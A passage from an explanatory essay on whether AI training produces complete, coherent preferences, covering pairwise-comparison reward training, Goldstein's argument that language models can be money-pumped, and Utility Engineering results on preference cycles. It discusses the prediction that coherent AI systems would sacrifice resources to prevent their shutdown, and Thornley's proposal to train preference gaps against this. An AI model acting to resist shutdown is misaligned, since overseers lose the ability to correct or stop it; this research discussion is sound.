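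Apart from exploitation, there is another reason to expect training to produce complete preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that the usual methods for training AI systems on human judgements assume that a reward or utility function can represent human preferences. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a model learns to give each answer a score. If someone can't rank two answers but has to pick one anyway, the method has no way to record that the preference is missing. The two scores may come out nearly equal, and then a tiny improvement to either answer would make it score higher. The method therefore treats gaps in preferences as indifference, as Hammond did.

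Training a system on such scores pushes it towards a complete ranking, even if it doesn't adopt them as its own utility function. But developers choose to train on these scores, and they could use something else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing preferences by several values, or by ranges of values. They also argue that expected utility theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency, and recommend building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only within a limited domain.

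Thornley used Gustafsson's book in 2023 to argue that no theorem supports the coherence argument, and has since proposed deliberately training AI systems to have preference gaps. The systems would have preferences among outcomes in which they run for the same length of time, but none between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, so they wouldn't give up anything to prevent shutdown. If this worked, the systems would be a counterexample to the prediction. The gaps would also have to survive the pressures that Grace describes.

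### Language models

Today's most capable AI systems are built on language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that this makes them exploitable in principle. He thinks a language model can't always imitate an agent that picks the action it expects to turn out best, because the model picks the words most likely to describe the choice.

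His simplest example is about beliefs. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to answering "yes" when someone asks whether A is true, 0.4 when they ask about B, and 0.8 when they ask about "A or B". If it always gives the most likely answer, it will deny A, deny B and affirm that one of them is true. Choices can go wrong in a similar way. Imagine that a model's probabilities are spread evenly over three rankings:

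- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. A model that always gives the most likely answer will therefore choose in a circle, even though each ranking is consistent. Goldstein argues that models that pick words at random according to their probabilities can also be exploited, and that people might use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous system.

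The argument rests on assumptions about what ideal probabilities would look like, including that the model remains uncertain about which option is preferable. It also mainly concerns models that face each choice in a separate conversation. Goldstein allows that a model might be coherent within one conversation, where its earlier choices are part of the text it responds to. The rules for avoiding money pumps require this kind of memory. A model that meets each offer in a new conversation doesn't know the whole series, so its losses wouldn't count as evidence of irrationality on Gustafsson's definition, but whether they count hardly matters to someone predicting whether the system will lose money.

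Measurements suggest that preference cycles are rare in practice. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked a range of language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, then fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models chose more decisively and answered more consistently across variations of the same question. Their choices also contained fewer cycles, which appeared in under 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. As models grew, the utility fitted to a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results.

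This is evidence for the trend that Omohundro and Yudkowsky predicted, though it doesn't show that avoiding exploitation caused it. It is weaker evidence for completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of emerging completeness, but a model that splits its answers evenly between two outcomes might be indifferent or might have a preferential gap, and the format makes it pick one in both cases.

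Small improvements could help distinguish gaps in a model's preferences from random noise in its choices. A researcher could ask a model many times to choose between a law career and a clarinet career, then repeat the question with a dollar added to one career, and again with the dollar added to the other. Suppose the model always prefers either career with the extra dollar to the same career without it, but splits its answers evenly between law and the clarinet in all three versions of the question. No utility scores with independent random noise can produce that pattern, because a dollar large enough to outweigh the noise when the careers are the same should also tip the choice between different careers. A set of outcomes that differ in large and unrelated ways would contain few comparisons like these, so a utility function could fit the answers well overall even if the model had many gaps.
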